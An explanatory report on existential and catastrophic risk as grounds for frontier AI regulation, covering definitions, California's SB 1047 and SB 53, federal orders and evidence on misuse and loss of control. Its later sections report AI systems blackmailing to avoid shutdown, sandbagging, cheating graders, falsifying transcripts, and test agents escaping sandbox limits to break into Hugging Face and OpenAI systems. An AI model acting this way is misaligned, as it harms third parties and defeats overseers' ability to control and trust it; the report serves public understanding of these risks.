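# Existential risk as a stated reason for regulating frontier AI models

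## What do existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control mean?

Since 2023, lawmakers and campaigners have cited existential risk as one reason to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models. They argue that these models might one day escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people, and that regulation should come before either happens. California's legislature passed a first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A second, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York, Illinois and the European Union have written their own rules, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. People in this debate use its terms loosely, so two people who talk about an AI "catastrophe" may mean events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

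### The models

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most such products run on a foundation model. SB 53, which appears in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. "General-purpose AI" means much the same thing and is more common in international documents.

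"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That is too vague for a statute, so the US state laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make up the model, to improve its outputs. Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer.

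The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also covered computing clusters, meaning linked machines, with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at exactly that speed would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

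Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a rough proxy for the model's ability and a rougher one for its danger, since a developer with more efficient methods can build an equally capable model with less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

Some of the arguments concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One way it might arrive is through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human work.

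### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its first careful definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes even severe global disasters if humanity could recover from them. Bostrom calls a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years extremely horrible, but both would count as endurable.

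In Bostrom's sense of "risk", calling AI an existential risk means assigning some probability to disaster given what we know now, not predicting that it will happen. He counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as an existential risk because some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody could be sure of that at the time.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides the possible outcomes into a world without humans, a world where civilisation has permanently collapsed, and a world where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form.

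The term "existential risk" covers more than extinction because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad but leave people alive. For example, a pandemic might reduce the survivors to permanent subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world forever. Greaves also points out that the wider concept is harder to apply in practice, because nobody living under such a regime could be certain that it was permanent. A court or regulator would have the same difficulty.

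"Humanity" is also a broad term. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* collects passages in which both Ord and Bostrom use it to include any intelligent successors humans may have. On Greaves's account, AI could even replace humans without an existential catastrophe if the replacements were intelligent and sentient, or if they created other beings whose lives went well.

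Congress used the narrow meaning of existential risk in the U.S. Code's *Title 6* (2022), which defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The same section separately defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events grave enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale.

In its plain sense, catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", so how large the harm must be is a matter of choice. Forecasters need a definition, and a tournament on existential risks set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to its research director, Ezra Karger, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think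 about existential risks*. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would meet even the threshold for catastrophe. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

The statutory thresholds are far lower, as the table shows. (It leaves out the damage to property that both California texts also count.)

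| Harm | Where the measure comes from | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | 51 or more |
| "Mass casualties" | "Critical harm" in SB 1047 | No number in the bill's definitions |
| A tenth of humanity dead within five years | "Catastrophe" in the forecasting tournament | About 800 million |
| Extinction | "Existential risk" in the U.S. Code | About 8 billion |

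The number of victims grows about 16 million times from the first row to the third, but only tenfold from the third to the last. Bostrom and Ord care most about that last step because humanity could not recover from it. A threshold of 50 deaths covers extinction only in the trivial sense that killing everyone would kill more than 50 people, and it also covers events no deadlier than an airliner crash.

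### Misuse and loss of control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control among the malfunctions. (Their "systemic" risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and the code of practice under that Act puts loss of control on the list.)

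Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. If a terrorist asks a model how to grow a pathogen and the model helps, the model has done what its user wanted, and the fault lies in the user's intent. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. A developer can reduce misuse by having the model refuse dangerous requests and by protecting its weights from theft. Guarding against loss of control requires ways to monitor the system, limit what it can access and shut it down. Both can happen in one event, since someone might deliberately release an uncontrollable system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional.

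Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether control can be regained. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The EU's code of practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The 2025 edition of the international report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition softened this slightly, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the new wording.

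Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of loss of control. Some writers think it requires superintelligence, while others think a sufficiently capable machine is enough. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

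Only the strict grade of loss of control is existential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, though it might permanently marginalize humanity. Misuse alone could also cause an existential catastrophe, if someone used a model to design a sufficiently lethal pathogen. Evidence of loss-of-control risk is therefore not automatically evidence of existential risk, or vice versa.

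People could lose control of AI in two ways. In what researchers call active loss of control, a system works against human oversight, for example by evading its monitors, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Popular accounts usually describe this kind and present it as sudden, though it need not be. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand control over to AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this to competitive pressure and to strong trust in the decisions that AI systems make. For example, one bank might let an AI system approve its loans because a rival does, and other firms and public offices might follow, until no one left on their staff could do the work unaided. This could happen without any system disobeying people or any single event that would raise an alarm.

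Research tends to leave out the gradual version. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* covers only AI that seeks power, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method.

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. A misaligned system pursues other goals. Misalignment is the usual explanation of how active loss of control would begin, although Stix and colleagues also count malfunctions as a possible trigger.

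### The legal terms

Many American statutes open with legislative findings, which state why the legislature acted. SB 53 has sixteen. In AGORA's copy of the text, one finding records a concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and lists loss of control among the examples. Findings impose no duties on companies. The operative text, which contains the definitions, commands and penalties, is binding, and a court may consult the findings when that text is unclear.

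A law can impose duties that apply whether or not anyone is hurt, or it can impose liability after harm occurs. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to shut it down promptly and to have a written safety protocol. Liability encourages caution because an injured person can sue the responsible party for money, but it depends on someone surviving to sue and on the defendant having enough money to pay. Ord argues more broadly that existential risks demand "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chance.

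Reasonable care is the care that a prudent person would take in light of foreseeable harm. Courts normally apply this standard after an accident, but the California Legislature wrote SB 1047 to impose it in advance, requiring developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The precautions this requires depend on how likely and how grave the harm is, and on what it would cost to prevent, so people who disagree about the probability of disaster will also disagree about what the law requires.

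SB 53 imposes disclosure duties on large developers. They must publish a frontier AI framework, which is their written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also follow their plans, in which they set their own danger thresholds.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, or state law displaces local law. If Congress preempted state rules on frontier models, SB 53 could lose its force without any vote in California. A state can also choose to defer to federal rules. For example, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

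Anyone who wants to know why a legislature regulated AI has four places to look. Two are the operative text and the findings. A third is the committee analysis, a memorandum that legislative staff write before a vote, usually with the author's case for the bill and a list of its supporters and opponents. The last is what advocates and sponsors say in hearings, letters and the press. (In California the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the sponsors are often outside groups.)

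These sources often differ. The findings of SB 1047 focus on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but its operative text also covered grave harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight. A finding in SB 53 says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the bill's duty to publish and follow a framework is not a general duty of care. Neither bill uses the words "extinction" or "existential" in its findings or definitions. If fear of extinction played a part, the evidence will be in the committee analyses and in what supporters told legislators.

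## How did human extinction become an argument put to lawmakers?

When California's legislators took up SB 1047 in 2024, the extinction argument for regulating AI was about a year old. Scientists, campaigners and company executives brought it to politicians over ten weeks in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Governments responded that autumn, mostly in milder language.

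### The spring of 2023

The campaign began with an open letter dated 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It warned that machines might flood the public with propaganda, automate even the jobs people enjoy, or eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and that society might "risk loss of control of our civilization". It did not use the word "extinction". Its footnotes are just as broad, citing both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. People could sign because of any one of these worries, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many feared the worst of them.

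The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, far stricter than the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required. As a precedent, a footnote cites an international principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard. No leading laboratory paused. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power, among other measures. Versions of these four appeared in later bills.

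On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), extinction came up through an apparent misunderstanding. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Blumenthal said jobs were his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman to name his. Altman talked about jobs and added that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

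Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that he feared the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but still did not mention extinction.

Altman proposed licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability, and he agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international standards. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level body, and he wanted independent scientists to have access to models before companies released them widely. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about the agency and asked Congress to regulate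 particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. People have argued ever since about whether the law should apply to the model or to its use.

The senators spent most of their questions on more immediate matters, such as false information about polling places, the decline of local newspapers and songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Several regretted how Congress had handled social media. Senator Richard Durbin said that the government had given online platforms "breathing space" and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. Senator Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late again. This argument for legislating early applies to any serious harm, and a senator can accept it without having a view on extinction.

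Altman left extinction out of his testimony, but two weeks after the hearing he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the statement on 30 May. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders had not signed.

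The statement was meant to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found hard to raise, according to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes. It does not ask for a law or even a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release and called for guardrails, new institutions and the kind of global cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

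The sentence is short enough for a legislator to quote in support of almost any bill, but it is limited as evidence. A signature shows that someone thinks the risk deserves priority, not how likely they think extinction is or which law they think would help. The signatures do show that the concern had spread well beyond campaigners. The heads of three companies building the most capable models had publicly warned that their field might lead to human extinction, though they continued to build them.

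### Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by listing dangers that include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security, and mentions loss of control later, in a definition.

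The definition is of a "dual-use foundation model", dual-use being the usual term for technology with both civilian and military applications. Such a model had to be broadly trained and very large. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously endangered national security, the economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. Biden's order gave three examples of how a model might do this:

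- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these describes active loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results.

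The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Until the department settled on a technical test, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. California's legislators later used both figures in SB 1047.

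Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They did not mention extinction, but they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible sources.

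The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies to manage them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they tested for and limited dangerous capabilities. None of this was binding. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", so nobody can cite it as official agreement that AI might end humanity. Some governments may still have been worried about extinction, since a text that so many governments must approve tends towards mild wording.

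### The American turn away from safety

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later in Paris, at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It treated AI mainly as a contest for global leadership but kept some of the earlier concerns, recommending that the government test frontier models for risks from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and support research on controlling AI systems. In December Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening sentence is about American "dominance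 across many domains", and the order criticizes state laws for creating a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The service's main example is Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, in which Trump asks developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it qualifies.

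Some concern about control remained. A presidential memorandum issued the same week directs national security agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The administration was also willing to intervene when it saw a security threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

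Campaigners asked for more as the federal government talked less about safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* (the institute's website gives the date as 22 September). Its more than 134,000 signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month halt to work on any model stronger than GPT-4. The 2025 statement would leave most AI development alone, but its prohibition has no end date. Lawmakers would also have to work out how to recognise superintelligence before anyone has built it.

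The bluntest version of the argument appeared that September in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

### What leaders said in 2026

Some of the pressure in 2026 came from inside the companies. In June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and warned about recursive self-improvement. Later Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of leading laboratories had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Executives had asked for licences and agencies in 2023, but these employees wanted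 help in slowing down, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

Trump rejected the warnings for most of the autumn. He called AI safety concerns a "hoax" after Amodei again urged an industry-wide slowdown and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that on 21 September he mocked people who had said "We'll all be dead". The next day he told the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

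Trump's later remarks are hard to interpret because the federal government has renamed AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that he had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*, but Trump uses the new term himself. Previty (2026) reports in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* that on 6 November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted more of it. He was probably praising AI in general rather than supporting the kind of superintelligence that the 2025 statement's signatories want to prohibit.

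Two weeks later, Trump sounded less sure. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post that collects these statements, notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

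The same post describes an essay published that week in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

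### Extinction and lesser harms in official texts

Few official texts on AI go as far as the 2023 extinction statement. In 2022 Congress defined existential risk as human extinction, but that definition places no duties on AI developers. Biden's order was about serious risks to security, the economy and public health, and the Bletchley governments warned of catastrophic harm but not extinction. Trump's June 2026 order is about cyberattacks. *Qiushi* wrote of human survival, but it is a party journal and cannot make law. Individual politicians such as Sherman can go further because they do not need approval for their wording.

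The milder wording can also win a bill more votes. A legislator who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still believe that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and can vote for a law against "catastrophic" harm on that basis. But readers cannot tell from the finished text how many of its supporters had extinction in mind.

Lawmakers defend rules on discrimination and deepfakes by pointing to harm that has already happened. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal listed housing discrimination, impersonation fraud and deepfakes among the harms that "we've seen". Biden's order stated that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Victims of these harms can testify, and the law can hold responsible the landlord who used a biased system or the person who made the deepfake. Because extinction would leave no one to testify, a legislature that wants to prevent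 it has to rely on tests, forecasts and smaller incidents.

Laws backed by evidence of past harm can still draw political opposition. In his December 2025 order, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" for criticism, arguing that it may force AI models to produce false results.

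## What evidence supports the dangers these laws name?

SB 1047, SB 53 and Biden's order have three dangers in common: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI that acts outside human control. Researchers have studied the first in controlled trials, and the second already has victims. Evidence for the third came mainly from laboratory tests until the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without supervision, using tools such as a web browser.)

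### Biological weapons

Anyone can already read about pathogens online, so researchers try to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives beyond an internet search. They usually give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare the results.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), plans from the group that used Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, against 25% for the internet-only group. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

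A later trial found much less benefit from language models when novices worked in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, the largest and longest randomised one of whether the models help novices with complex biological tasks in such a setting. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with the internet alone.

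The models seemed to help with some steps. In growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also needed less time and fewer attempts. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled a novice's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

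The result may have been weak because novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Many tests of models' biological knowledge use questions written by experts in technical language, so high scores may overstate how much a model would help a beginner. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may get more help from a model and would be more dangerous even without one.

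Two developers have added safeguards without firm evidence that their models needed them. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections against the theft of its weights and against requests for help with weapons. It said it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, but had not established that it did. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions show only that the two companies could no longer prove their models safe in this respect, so they are not proof of danger.

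### Cyberattacks

Criminals and spies have used AI models in real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the second campaign, although Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and some security researchers complained that the November report gave too little technical detail for them to check it.

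In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outside assessments are especially useful. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed whether the model's cyber capabilities were "overhyped". It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

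The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tried Mythos on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

Of the three dangers, this one has the best evidence that AI is already causing harm, but the evidence that the harm could be catastrophic is much weaker. Anthropic's reports describe theft, extortion and espionage, but no deaths, and no damage near the $500 million threshold SB 1047 set for critical harm.

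### Tests for loss of control

The best-known test of active loss of control is a blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025). The test gave 16 models from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use.

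In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI counted "covert actions", in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information, for example by failing a test on purpose. OpenAI's o3 did this in 13% of runs across a wide set of tests. Training it to reason about written rules against deception reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats its situation as real.

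Newer models still misbehave in tests, though at very different rates. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a task is far milder than resisting shutdown, and the wide spread suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce it. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

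Some researchers doubt that tests like these reveal much about how models are disposed to behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to experiments in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into behaviour that had simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in much of the work on scheming, along with too few control conditions and too little theory. On this view, a model that finds a threat of shutdown and a compromising secret in the same inbox may simply be continuing the story the researchers wrote.

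Artificial tests can also understate the danger if models behave better when they detect a test. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it judged the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. Running more tests of the same kind cannot easily settle whether such tests overstate the danger more than they understate it, which is why incidents that nobody staged attracted so much attention in 2026.

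### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents then broke into OpenAI's own systems. No human had directed them to attack either company.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when several research models were in training. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. Agents discovered that they could reach the internet through this service and use it as a message board by leaving files for one another. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in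 early July did not know how much it mattered. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be unsolvable. By 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks had set up a new message board.

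OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate alongside a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became a kind of manager and handed out hundreds of assignments. Within four hours, according to the report, the agents had a method for producing the flag for any task.

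That would have been enough to pass, but agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check.

About 700 agents joined in. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's analysis, which The Decoder reports, found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. They were trying to pass a test. The Decoder says their goal was to steal the solutions, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

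From 13 July some agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and contacted the FBI.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the episode was not just an accident. Some recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One paused because it judged the attack unauthorised, then treated another agent's "GO" message as permission and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. These were small trials. Greenblatt adds that agents only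 rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer, but human overseers rely on the same records.

Ordinary security failures contributed too. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses with customers. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT set-up made a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training afterwards.

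The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says any important redactions are disclosed in the report. The investigators did not examine the security damage or OpenAI's remedies, so on those points the public has only the companies' accounts.

Another case came out in September. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki in May or June, and that OpenAI had known for weeks before acknowledging it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company had classed the episode as misalignment rather than a security incident. Fortune (2026) noted that the European Commission has confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. Researchers then found traces of agents on more websites. According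 to a second Fortune (2026) report, these agents had permission to use the web, so they had not needed to escape from anything.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests. The models therefore reached these systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

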